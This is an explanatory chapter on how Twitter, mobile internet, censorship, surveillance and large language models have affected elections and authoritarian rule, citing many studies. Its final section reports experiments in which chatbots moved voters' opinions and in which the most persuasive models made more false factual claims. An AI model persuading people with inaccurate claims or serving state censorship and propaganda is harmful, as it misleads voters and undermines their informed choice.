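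Counties with many Twitter users are younger, more urban and more Democratic, so Fujiwara and colleagues needed differences in Twitter use that were unrelated to politics. They used the South by Southwest festival of March 2007, where Twitter ran an advertising campaign that made it popular. Some counties happened to have more people who followed the festival's account and joined Twitter that month. Their friends joined too, and these counties still had more users years later. As a check, the researchers compared them with counties whose festival followers had joined earlier, and found that election results in the two groups did not differ systematically before Twitter existed, as far back as 1924.

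Surveys suggested that the change came from independents and moderates switching to the Democratic candidate. The content they saw is a likely reason. Fujiwara and colleagues classified more than 460 million tweets about presidential candidates, and those about Trump in 2016 and 2020 were 70% more likely to lean Democratic than Republican. Trump's own tweets may also have put off moderates or provoked others to criticize him.

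Twitter lowered Trump's vote by the same estimated amount in 2016, when he was the out-party's candidate, and in 2020, when he was president. It also lowered his vote in the 2016 Republican primaries, when he was an outsider. It had no detectable effect on House or Senate races, which people tweeted about much less. What users wrote apparently mattered more than whether the candidate held office.

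The comparison between counties does not measure any votes Trump may have gained from news coverage of his tweets. Television and newspapers reported the tweets everywhere, so people in counties with few Twitter users heard about them too.

An unpublished natural experiment by Rotesi (2019) followed basketball players with Twitter accounts as they moved between teams, and found instead that social media lowered the Democratic vote in the presidential elections from 2008 to 2016. Fujiwara and colleagues object that Rotesi combined all these elections in one estimate, so readers cannot see how the effect changed over time or whether the places that gained players already voted differently before Twitter existed. The objection is reasonable and the festival study is stronger, but the conflicting results are a reason to be cautious about any general claim that social media helps one party.

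The direction of the effect may also have changed since 2020, because Twitter changed owners. Twitter suspended Trump after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, while he was still president. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022, reversed the suspension and changed which posts were most visible. Many critics said the changes favored conservatives. Anyone could still open an account, but the owner decided who kept one and how many people saw their posts. Governments have also responded to the spread of internet access, and its effects on governing parties are a separate question from Twitter's effects in the United States.

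### Message testing

Online campaigning also made it cheaper to find out which messages work. A campaign can recruit thousands of people over the internet, randomly assign them to watch different versions of an advertisement or none at all, and compare their survey answers. It can then spend its advertising budget on the version that changed opinion most.

*How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 146 such experiments from the 2018 and 2020 US elections, in which 51 campaigns used the testing company Swayable to try out 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. The researchers had Swayable's complete archive, so their results do not depend on which experiments someone chose to publish.

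The advertisements differed in persuasiveness by small but useful amounts. Common theories of persuasion did little to predict which ones would work, and their predictions varied with the context. Testing is therefore valuable, because campaigns cannot reliably choose their best advertisement by judgment alone. But a better advertisement helps little if a campaign cannot afford to show it to many people. Hewitt and colleagues concluded that the gains go mainly to well-funded campaigns, so experiments can increase the influence of money in elections.

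A simple example shows why. The prices are invented, but the two larger budgets are close to the average amounts that US House challengers and incumbents raised in 2020. Suppose advertising wins one vote for every $1,000 spent. A test costs $50,000 and finds an advertisement that is 20% more persuasive than the one the campaign would otherwise have used. The votes won with testing are then

votes = 1.2 × (budget − 50,000) / 1,000

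| Budget | Votes without testing | Votes with testing | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 100 | 60 | −40 |
| $400,000 | 400 | 420 | +20 |
| $2,700,000 | 2,700 | 3,180 | +480 |

The test costs the same for every campaign, but its benefit grows with the amount the campaign then spends on advertising. A campaign with less than $300,000 loses votes by testing, because the money would win more votes if spent on airtime. The challenger, with $400,000, gains 5% more votes from its advertising, and the incumbent, with $2.7 million, gains 18% more. If both test, the incumbent's lead from advertising grows from 2,300 votes to 2,760.

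Diminishing returns would reduce the incumbent's gain. The real benefit may also be smaller than the one measured in tests, because the tests record what people say soon after watching, and some of the effect fades before election day.

Cheaper tests would raise the challenger's percentage gain more than the incumbent's. At $5,000 a test, the challenger would gain about 19% and the incumbent about 20%, so testing would hardly change the ratio between them. The incumbent's lead would still grow to 2,760 votes, because a similar percentage gain adds more votes to a larger campaign.

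Candidates can also share the cost of testing. If a national party tests a message about health care once and passes the result to 50 of its House challengers, each gets the better advertisement for a fiftieth of the cost of the test. An out-party can do this as easily as a governing party. An outsider running against both has to pay for the whole test or guess which message works better.

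## Mobile internet and the response of governments from 2007 to 2025

Social media could reach only voters who were online. In 2007 the world had about 4 mobile broadband subscriptions for every 100 people, and by 2018 it had 70. This growth began with third-generation (3G) networks, the first phone networks on which people could browse freely, watch videos and post their own. In countries where the government controlled newspapers and television, 3G gave many people their first regular source of political news from outside the government.

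### Confidence in government

Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya (2020), in *3G Internet and Confidence in Government*, measured how 3G networks changed people's opinions of their governments. They matched maps of 3G coverage, weighted by population, to Gallup World Poll interviews with 840,537 people in 2,232 regions of 116 countries between 2008 and 2017. Gallup asked whether people had confidence in the national government, the courts and the honesty of elections, and whether they thought corruption was widespread in government.

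Regions that got 3G early differed from those that got it late, so they compared each region with itself as its coverage grew. Leaving out the control variables, their equation is

A = γG + φ + τ + ε

A is 1 if a respondent has confidence in the national government and 0 otherwise. G is the share of the region's population with 3G coverage that year. φ is a baseline for each region, τ is a baseline for each year, and ε is the unexplained variation. The estimate of γ was −0.063. In the average region G rose by 0.39 over the decade, so 3G lowered confidence by 0.063 × 0.39, or about 2.5 percentage points, from an average of 51%. Among rural residents the fall was 3.5 points. The share of people who thought their government was corrupt rose by 1.4 points, from 77%. On a combined measure of all four answers, a decade of 3G worsened views of government as much as a 2.2-point rise in national unemployment.

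Guriev and colleagues checked whether phone companies had expanded fastest where confidence was already falling. In 452 regions where 3G coverage jumped by more than 50 percentage points in a single year, approval fell right after the jump and had not been falling before it. Older 2G networks, which carried calls and texts but hardly any internet, did not reduce approval. 3G also did not make people less satisfied with their lives or less confident in the local police, whom they could judge from their own experience.

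Guriev and colleagues also tested the relationship using lightning. Strikes cause power surges that damage network equipment, so 3G spread more slowly in regions with frequent lightning, especially in poorer countries, where companies were less able to afford protection. They used lightning to predict coverage and compared this predicted coverage with approval, after allowing for terrain, population density and each region's initial coverage. Approval again fell as coverage grew. In the poorer half of countries, the estimated fall was about two and a half times as large as in the ordinary comparison.

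The lightning test is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size. Its estimate for poorer countries converts to a persuasion rate of 115%, which is possible only if people with phones passed the message on to people without them. The ordinary comparison gives a rate of at most 17.6% worldwide, somewhat above the 11.6% for Fox News.

Approval fell most among people who had not finished secondary school, while people with a university education did not change their opinion. Less-educated voters also moved the most in Prior's study of 1960s television, but they moved toward incumbents, who supplied much of their own coverage. Governments that did not censor the internet did not supply most of what people saw on their phones.

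### Corruption and clean governments

In the least corrupt countries, 3G raised approval of the government rather than lowering it. Guriev and colleagues ranked 104 countries by how much space the Economist Intelligence Unit's reports to investors gave to corruption, and divided them into 13 groups of eight. The gain appeared in the cleanest group (Denmark, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom). It remained when they extended the group to the 13 cleanest countries and disappeared when they added the fourteenth, the United States. *Political Implications of the Rise of Mobile Broadband Internet*, a summary of the research from FREE Policy Briefs, puts the share of countries where approval rose at about 10%.

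Their explanation is that people change their minds when news differs from what they expected. A Dane who reads about bribery in other countries may decide that the Danish government is better than she thought. In a country where state television has hidden the government's corruption, almost any independent report is worse news than people expected.

Real scandals did more damage where people had 3G, as they should if this is right. In regions with full coverage, a typical increase in corruption incidents (one standard deviation) lowered the share of people who believed their government was clean by 2.9 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points in regions without 3G, where the fall could have been due to chance. The Panama Papers, a leak of 11.5 million documents about offshore companies in April 2016, had a similar effect. Outside low-income countries, the gap in perceived corruption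 between regions with and without 3G widened more after the leak in countries that had more companies in it. Some of the lost approval was therefore deserved. False stories may have caused some of it too, but Guriev and colleagues had no data to measure how much.

In March 2017 the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny posted a 50-minute documentary on YouTube about the wealth of Dmitry Medvedev, the prime minister. No Russian television channel mentioned it, but two weeks later 4.5% of Russians had watched it and another 15.4% had heard of it, including almost one in ten of those who had never used the internet. Medvedev's approval rating fell by 10 points in a month, which had never happened to him before. But Russians could not vote on Medvedev alone, and he kept his job until Vladimir Putin replaced him in January 2020.

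### Votes in Europe

Guriev and colleagues studied 102 parliamentary elections in 33 European democracies between 2007 and 2018 to find out whether lost approval led governing parties to lose votes. In the average district, 3G coverage rose from 37% of the population to 90% over a decade. The table gives the estimated effect of that rise. Populist parties here are those that claim to represent ordinary people against a self-serving elite.

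| Parties | Average vote share | Effect of a decade of 3G growth |
|---|---|---|
| Party of the prime minister or other top executive | 30% | −4.7 points |
| The two largest parties at the first election | 56% | −4.7 points |
| Right-wing populists | 13.6% | +4.6 points |
| Left-wing populists | 6.5% | +3.6 points |
| All populists, including those of neither wing | 26% | +6.1 points |
| Greens | Not given | About zero |
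| All non-populist opposition parties | Not given | No significant effect |

In most of these countries, two large parties had taken turns in government for decades. When voters turned against the governing party, the other usually benefited. The growth of 3G broke this pattern. The governing party lost votes, but the established opposition parties gained none. 3G therefore hurt incumbents in the party contest, and the winners were outsiders in the regime contest.

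Populists lost this benefit once they governed. They held power at some point during the period in eight of the countries, including Hungary, Poland and Italy, and 3G reduced their vote there, as it did for other governing parties. This makes sense if much of what people read on their phones was criticism of whoever was in charge. Once in government, a populist party has to answer for scandals it could have blamed on the elite while in opposition.

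Criticism of the government does not explain why other opposition parties failed to gain. Guriev and colleagues suggest that populists had a greater need for a channel that bypassed journalists, and that their messages were simpler. The Greens ask voters to make sacrifices for the planet, which is harder to put in a short post than an attack on politicians. The timing could also be a coincidence. Europe had a debt crisis and a large inflow of refugees in the same years, and voters angry about either might have turned to populists even without mobile internet.

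The European estimates are weaker evidence than the worldwide survey. The lightning test does not work in Europe because the region is too rich for lightning to have slowed the spread of its networks. The controls also do not account for everything that happened in one country in one year. The survey does not match the votes very well either, since across Europe as a whole 3G had almost no effect on approval of the government, and only rural residents became more critical. Seven of the eight least corrupt countries, where approval rose, are in the election data, so governing parties in those countries may have lost much less than 4.7 points.

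Part of the change came from people staying home, as turnout fell by about 2 points. The populists gained only 2.5 points as a share of all registered voters, but that gain still means some voters switched.

### Malaysia, South Africa and Italy

Malaysia's ruling coalition, the Barisan Nasional, had governed since independence and tightly controlled newspapers and television. But from 1996 it invested heavily in technology, and to attract foreign companies it promised not to censor the internet. Opposition blogs and independent news sites flourished. In the 2008 election the coalition lost its two-thirds majority in parliament for the first time since 1969, and the opposition won five of the thirteen states.

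Miner (2015), in *The unintended consequences of internet diffusion*, estimated that the internet accounted for 6.6 points of the swing against the coalition, nearly half the total. He compared districts near and far from internet providers' main cables, because distant districts cost more to connect. An earlier draft, Miner (2011), found that distance from the cables was unrelated to shifts in the vote before the internet arrived.

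The draft also contains a model of why a government can go on controlling the press while it loses control of the news. Suppose a newspaper could earn 100 by exposing a scandal if it had the story to itself. If a share Φ of voters is online and the websites take half of those readers, the newspaper's earnings from the story are

earnings = 100 × (1 − Φ/2)

The government has to pay the newspaper at least that much to keep quiet. The price falls from 100 with nobody online to 80 with 40% online, so the internet makes the press cheaper to buy. Once more than half of voters are online, paying is pointless, because a majority will learn of the scandal anyway. But if online voters are crowded into a few populous districts, the government can still win most of the seats, so it may go on paying. The model assumes that a government cannot afford to silence websites, which was roughly true of Malaysia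 after its promise but never true of China.

Malaysia's governing coalition stayed in office in 2008. An article on openDemocracy later used the country as an example of how the internet can help people protest without truly threatening an authoritarian system. The coalition lost power in 2018 after a corruption scandal over a state investment fund, so the internet may have contributed to a defeat that came ten years later.

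In South Africa, the ruling party's main established opponents gained votes too. *Mobile Internet access and political outcomes* (Donati, 2023) found that 3G lowered the ruling party's share in the 2016 municipal elections by 3 percentage points and raised turnout by 2. More parties also ran, and there were more protests. An earlier version of the paper estimated the ruling party's loss at almost 7 points, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the method. In Malawi, *Mobile Internet and the Quality of Elections in Low-Income Democracies* (Yeandle, 2025) found that both the ruling party's vote and irregularities at polling stations fell in places that had just received 3G. The ruling party may have lost votes there partly because cheating became harder.

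In Italy, internet access did not help outsiders until someone organized them. Campante, Durante and Sobbrio (2018), in *Politics 2.0*, used the layout of the old telephone network, which made broadband cheaper to provide in some towns than in others, to estimate broadband's effects on politics. Until 2008 broadband reduced turnout in parliamentary elections, as television had in the United States. It also helped local protest groups form online. After 2008 these groups came together in the Five Star Movement, a new populist party, and the loss of turnout largely reversed. Many of those who had stopped voting had probably lost interest in the existing parties rather than in politics.

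Brazil's rules gave Jair Bolsonaro almost no free television time in 2018 because his party had so few seats in Congress. He campaigned mainly on WhatsApp, which many Brazilians could use without paying for data, and won the presidency with 55% of the vote in the runoff. He averaged 63.4% of the vote in areas where more than half of people had 3G coverage, and 40.7% where fewer than a tenth did. This is only a correlation, and the areas also differed in wealth and other ways. Supporters also used WhatsApp to spread false stories, which fact-checkers had trouble seeing because the messages were private.

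### Protest in Russia

Where elections cannot remove a regime, challengers may gain more from organizing than from changing opinions. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) separated the effects of organizing and opinion change in Russia, where large protests followed the parliamentary election of December 2011. The paper studied VK, the country's most popular social network. VK's founder, Pavel Durov, first offered it to students at his university in St. Petersburg, and they invited friends from home. Cities that happened to send more students there while Durov was studying there therefore had more VK users later.

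A 10% increase in a city's users of VK, a Russian social network, raised the probability of a protest by 4.6% and the number of protesters by 19%. Yet VK did not turn people against the government, which had more support in cities with more users. It apparently helped the minority who already opposed Putin find each other and agree on a time and place to protest, while the majority saw content that was neutral or friendly to him.

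The Russian findings concern VK, a social network, rather than 3G, and rely mostly on data from before 3G became common. This may explain why they seem to conflict with the worldwide fall in approval. Guriev and colleagues also see no contradiction between protest and approval, because a protest needs only a motivated minority, while approval ratings reflect the whole population.

The protests did not stop Putin from returning to the presidency in 2012. Durov left VK in 2014, and shareholders friendly to the Kremlin took full control of it, much as Gazprom had taken over NTV. In 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, Russia blocked Facebook and Twitter.

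### Censorship

Guriev and colleagues found that 3G lowered approval of the government where the internet was free, but heavy censorship removed this effect, even though 3G brought just as many homes online. They divided countries by the advocacy group Freedom House's score for limits on online content. Approval fell most where the government controlled newspapers and television but left the internet alone, as in Malaysia.

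Governments that censor the internet may also differ from others in other ways, such as competence. Guriev and colleagues found no link between censorship and the education or earlier careers of a country's leaders, which makes competence a less likely explanation. People in such countries may also be afraid to criticize the government to an interviewer. This fear would distort the comparison if it grew as people came to believe that the state could read their phones, but not if it stayed constant, because each region is compared with itself over time.

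A cruder method is to switch the network off. India and Sri Lanka have shut down mobile networks for limited periods, and Uganda has cut off the internet around elections. *Pulling through elections by pulling the plug* (Garbe, 2023) points out that opposition supporters can use the internet to report electoral malpractice, which gives a government a reason to disconnect everyone during an election. A shutdown also stops businesses and the government's own supporters from using the network, so few regimes can maintain one for long.

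China censors social media selectively. In a 2013 study, King, Pan and Roberts collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media services before the censors could delete them, and later checked which had been deleted. The censors removed posts about events that might bring crowds into the streets, even when the posts supported the government. Posts that criticized leaders and policies were no more likely than others to be removed. Such criticism can help the central leadership learn which local officials are unpopular.

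The government also writes its own posts. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument* (2017), by the same three researchers, used leaked emails from one district's propaganda office, which contained more than 43,000 posts that the office had arranged. Most of the writers were government employees. They hardly ever argued with critics or defended a policy. They praised the country, its history and the Communist Party, and they posted in bursts when unrest seemed likely. King and colleagues estimated that the government produces about 448 million such posts a year. That estimate extrapolates from a single district and could be far off, but the findings about the posts' content do not depend on it. Praise for revolutionary heroes will not convince someone who is angry about a land seizure, but it may crowd out posts about a protest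 that he would otherwise have read.

### What happens without the firewall

To test what students would do if censorship no longer stopped them, Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave a random selection of university students in Beijing a free tool to bypass the national firewall and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half never used it, and almost none of those who did spent time on foreign news sites.

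For a few months, some of the students could also earn small rewards in quizzes whose answers were in uncensored news. These students began to read such news and kept reading it after the rewards stopped. They learned more about events that the government had censored, trusted the government less and grew more pessimistic about the Chinese economy. They passed little of this on to their roommates.

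The students' lack of interest explains how a firewall can work even when people can get around it. In the earlier model of reach and cost, a challenger could overcome a 90% block if messages became cheap enough, but only on the assumption that people read whatever reaches them. In Beijing, uncensored news was free and easy to open, yet most students did not read it because they did not know it was worth having. An opposition movement abroad therefore gains few such readers by making its articles cheaper.

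The students in the experiment attended elite universities and had good prospects under the existing system. Navalny's film reached people who had no internet, so word of mouth can be much stronger when the news is a story about a famous person.

### Facial recognition and later protest

Censorship limits what people learn from each other, and surveillance makes it riskier to act on what they learn. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied how Chinese local governments used facial recognition, a form of AI that identifies people from camera images. They collected 28,023 contracts between AI firms and police or other security agencies, and matched them to news reports of local protests, demands and threats.

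Security agencies bought more facial recognition AI in the quarter after unrest in their prefecture, a unit of local government. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest raised purchases by about 0.2 standard deviations. The agencies also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying the facial recognition AI, they were hiring fewer police, and more of the new recruits worked at desks.

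Whether the technology prevented protest is harder to establish, because the places that bought the most of it were those with the most unrest. Beraja and colleagues partly addressed this problem by using the weather. When protests break out in several parts of China on the same day, local rain or thunder helps determine whether a given city has one too. They used the weather to predict how much unrest each place would have, and compared places that had already bought a lot of facial recognition with places that had bought little.

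In a prefecture with an average amount of facial recognition AI, a one-standard-deviation increase in protest-prone weather raised unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where the amount of AI was one standard deviation higher, the increase was 0.69, or about a quarter less. When agencies had bought cameras along with the AI, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest. Facial recognition bought by public banks, hospitals and schools did not reduce it either, so the result does not simply reflect modern or well-run local governments.

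Although the weather varied at random, governments chose what surveillance to buy, and in some versions of the analysis the estimate for AI without cameras is barely distinguishable from zero. Governments that buy surveillance may also be better at keeping protests out of the news, which would make unrest appear to fall. This is less likely because Beraja and colleagues found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently. They do not claim that China's stability depends mainly on AI.

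The purchases also improved the technology. Two years after its first security contract in a place with recent unrest, a firm was producing about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses. Such firms also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Protests therefore helped pay for tools that other governments could buy, while opposition movements have no comparable way to turn unrest into better technology.

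### AI in censorship and propaganda

Language models can now do some of the work that human censors used to do. TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* (2025) described a database of 133,000 examples meant to teach a model which content to flag, including complaints about pollution, fraud and labor disputes, political satire, and discussion of Taiwan. Older systems searched for banned words, which users avoided with puns and allusions, but a model can recognize a veiled complaint that contains no banned word. Nobody has established who built the system or how widely it was used, so the database is stronger evidence that someone intended to censor this way than that the system had any effect.

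There is better evidence on propaganda. *Generative Propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) examines a website with ties to Russia that began using OpenAI's models to rewrite articles in 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and readers in a survey experiment found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones. But the site was aimed at foreigners, whereas a government can already reach its own citizens through television and schools.

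### Persuasion or silence

On average, government approval did not change as 3G spread in censored countries, where the government had the most influence over what people saw. This suggests that online propaganda did not win many people over. China's fabricated posts avoid argument, and its facial recognition reduces protests without giving anyone a reason to like the government. These regimes seem to have gained from digital technology mostly by silencing and monitoring people.

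Persuasion still matters, because the regimes had done much of it before the phones arrived. The students in Chen and Yang's study did not look for foreign news partly because they trusted the news they already had, and that trust fell once they read other sources. Censorship protects opinions that schools and state television have already formed. The main evidence that a social network can increase support for a government is the higher support among VK users, which dates from a time when Russia hardly censored the internet.

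How long challengers kept their advantage depended on what the government could do about it. Where the internet stayed free, the effect of 3G on government approval did not weaken between 2008 and 2017. But the advantage belonged to whoever was out of office, so Bolsonaro and other populists lost it when they won. Bolsonaro was defeated as the sitting president in 2022. In Russia, the opposition had about two years between the protests of 2011 and the change of control at VK, and it could use YouTube for longer. Navalny went to prison in 2021 and died there in 2024. In China, the firewall was in place before most people had a phone that could show a video, so challengers there had little advantage to begin with.

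## How persuasive and how cheap AI became from 2023 to 2026

Political campaigns have always needed people to argue with voters one at a time. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now hold these conversations instead. Researchers have measured how persuasive the models are, mostly by paying people to report their opinions in an online survey before and after talking with a chatbot.

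The early experiments tested written messages. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found in three experiments with 4,829 people that AI-written messages changed readers' views on policies such as an assault weapons ban and a carbon tax. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reported that tailoring a message to the reader or making it interactive did not clearly make it more persuasive than a generic one.

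A much larger set of experiments contradicted the finding about conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that a conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model. The difference was 52% for GPT-4.5.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

These experiments, published in *Science* in December 2025, involved 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a 100-point scale, then talked for an average of nine minutes with a model that argued for one side. Hackenburg and colleagues compared their final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation. The researchers also varied the model's size, training and instructions, and the information it had about the participant.

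| Change | Added persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in the main training | 1.6 |
| A newer GPT-4o (March 2025 instead of August 2024), about equal in size but with different further training | 3.5 |
| Picking the most persuasive of several draft replies, open-weight models | 2.3 |
| The same method, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | 2.3 |
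| Giving the model information about the participant | 0.4 |

Open-weight models are those whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Further training, the adjustments a developer makes after the main training, mattered more than size. Going by the table, a model would need more than a hundred times the computing power to gain as much persuasiveness as GPT-4o did from a change in its further training.

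Personalization did little to make the models more persuasive, even when they were given a participant's age, party, ideology and reasons for holding an opinion. The detailed voter databases that large parties spent decades building therefore add little to the models' persuasiveness, though they still help a campaign decide whom to contact.

The models that made the most factual claims tended to be the most persuasive and the least accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were rated accurate in fact-checking, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product rather than a cause of persuasiveness, because when Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it did not become more persuasive. They estimated that a system combining all the most persuasive choices would move opinions by 15.9 points on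 average, and by 26.5 among people who started out opposed, with about 30% of its claims inaccurate.

### Small open-weight models against frontier models

If only the largest commercial models were persuasive, the companies that own them would decide who could use persuasive AI. Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether a small open-weight model could match larger ones. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the small model drafted at least 12 replies and the trained GPT-4o chose one. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B, which can run on a laptop, moved opinions by about 9 points, up from about 6 without it.

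That matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), which scored 8.6 points. The small model still fell short of the best frontier model, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which scored 11.8. The system also depended on an AI company, because the scorer was a modified GPT-4o running on OpenAI's service. An open-weight scorer might work as well, but the experiments did not test one.

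*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) also reports that some models with 32 billion parameters competed well with larger ones at persuasion. The "voter" in that test was another AI model, which may not react as a person would, so the result adds little evidence about how well these models persuade people.

### Well-known candidates are harder to move

In another study, published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for candidates in three national elections. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron 2026) reports the results. Two months before the 2024 US presidential election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland in 2025, chatbots moved the other side's voters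 by about 10 points.

David Rand, a senior author of the study, attributes the difference to how much people already knew. He told 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections* that Americans had followed both candidates for years, and that people who have already heard many arguments respond less to new ones. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* reports that the largest shift came in a test where 500 people talked with chatbots about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelics.

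Ballot measures usually involve less familiar arguments than presidential races, which would explain why voters' opinions on issues are often easier to change than their opinions of candidates. But Canadians and Poles changed their opinions of candidates about as much as the British participants changed theirs on issues, so familiarity seems to matter more than whether the subject is a person or a policy. In Kalla and Broockman's field experiments, campaign contact had almost no effect in general elections but worked in ballot measures, which fits the same explanation.

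A little-known challenger should therefore gain more from a persuasive chatbot than a famous incumbent. The challenger is also more vulnerable to attacks, because voters who know nothing about a candidate are just as open to the incumbent's case against that candidate.

The American results are stronger evidence about people's feelings than about their votes. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes that participants also knew the AI would try to persuade them, and it is unclear whether the effects would be the same in a real campaign.

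### AI against expert humans

None of this shows whether a chatbot is more persuasive than a skilled person. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, using 18,978 conversations aimed at persuading 6,923 people. Each participant typed messages to a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. In the first three experiments, they discussed one of ten British policy questions, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI models included Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and xAI's Grok 4.20.

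The human persuaders had a strong reason to do well, since the best four in most groups won prizes of £250 to £1,000. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They voted on which positions everyone would argue and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. The table shows each group's effect on opinion compared with a chat about a neutral subject.

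| Human persuaders | Number | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the coaching, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practice against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. The AI's 4.1-point lead after coaching compares them only with the AI in the same experiment. Measured the same way, its lead over the debaters before coaching was 6.0 points. Coaching appears to have narrowed the gap, but the debaters' improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as high as the AI's average.

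The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. It answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI models wait about 92 seconds and keep their replies to roughly the length of the debaters', the models' lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error from −1.7 to 1.6 points. The restricted models made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims was closely correlated with the effect on opinion.

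The comparison is limited because the human persuaders could not paste in prepared text. A campaign volunteer with a file of good answers could, and might close part of the gap with AI. Canvassers also usually work face to face, where they may do better than in writing. The result is therefore strong evidence about text messages and online chat, but much weaker evidence about doorstep conversations.

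### From opinions to actions

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for seven years. They increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat. Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

AI can also persuade people to sign petitions with their real names and email addresses, which is closer to politics than the easy act of giving away a pound they have just received. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask people to sign real British petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7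 in another.

The versions of the AI that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most petition signatures. Telling the model to use facts was among the best ways to change minds but the worst of eight ways to get people to sign. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the petition, while opinions changed mainly among people who didn't. An AI that gets supporters to act is most useful to a candidate or party that already has many supporters.

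### How long the effects last

Television advertising lost most of its effect within two weeks in Gerber's Texas experiment. The effects of AI conversations lasted longer in the *Levers* experiments, where 36% to 42% of the change in opinion remained after a month.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments answered. After a median of ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (uncertainty range 0.4 to 3.3). The effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. The follow-up is somewhat weaker evidence than the original experiments because the researchers did not register a plan for it in advance.

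A single short conversation still had some effect ten months later, which is surprising and makes it less likely that participants were only being polite to the researchers. But a conversation in January would help a campaign little in November. As with television, candidates who can keep reaching voters until the end have the advantage.

### Frontier models against campaign advertisements

In late 2024 AI was about as persuasive as a good campaign video. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued to some people that immigrants in the US illegally should qualify for in-state college tuition, while others watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points at first, and about 5 points of that remained five weeks later. A second test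 compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds and also found no advantage for AI.

By August 2025 AI had become more persuasive than campaign advertisements. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments. On the tuition question, four models raised support by an average of 20.3 points, while a campaign advertisement raised it by 13.5. On the minimum wage, the models moved opinion by 13.6 points and an advertisement by an estimated 5.9. The second comparison is less reliable because a technical fault stopped the advertisement from playing, so the estimate is adapted from the earlier study.

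The models' lead over advertisements is also measured per person reached. It would shrink or disappear if measured per minute of a voter's attention, because a conversation takes several minutes and an advertisement takes one at most.

In November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most persuasive of four newer models, at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Google's Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. The margins of error on these averages are wide, but the order was the same on both issues. The instruction to use facts, which had worked well in the British experiments, made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. A campaign therefore has to test the model it plans to use rather than rely on published advice about how to instruct models. As with advertisements, testing is worth more to campaigns that reach more people.

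### The cost of a persuaded voter

All these experiments paid people to take part. Chen and colleagues also estimated what it would cost to persuade voters who have to be found first. Their calculation amounts to

cost per persuaded voter = c / (e × s)

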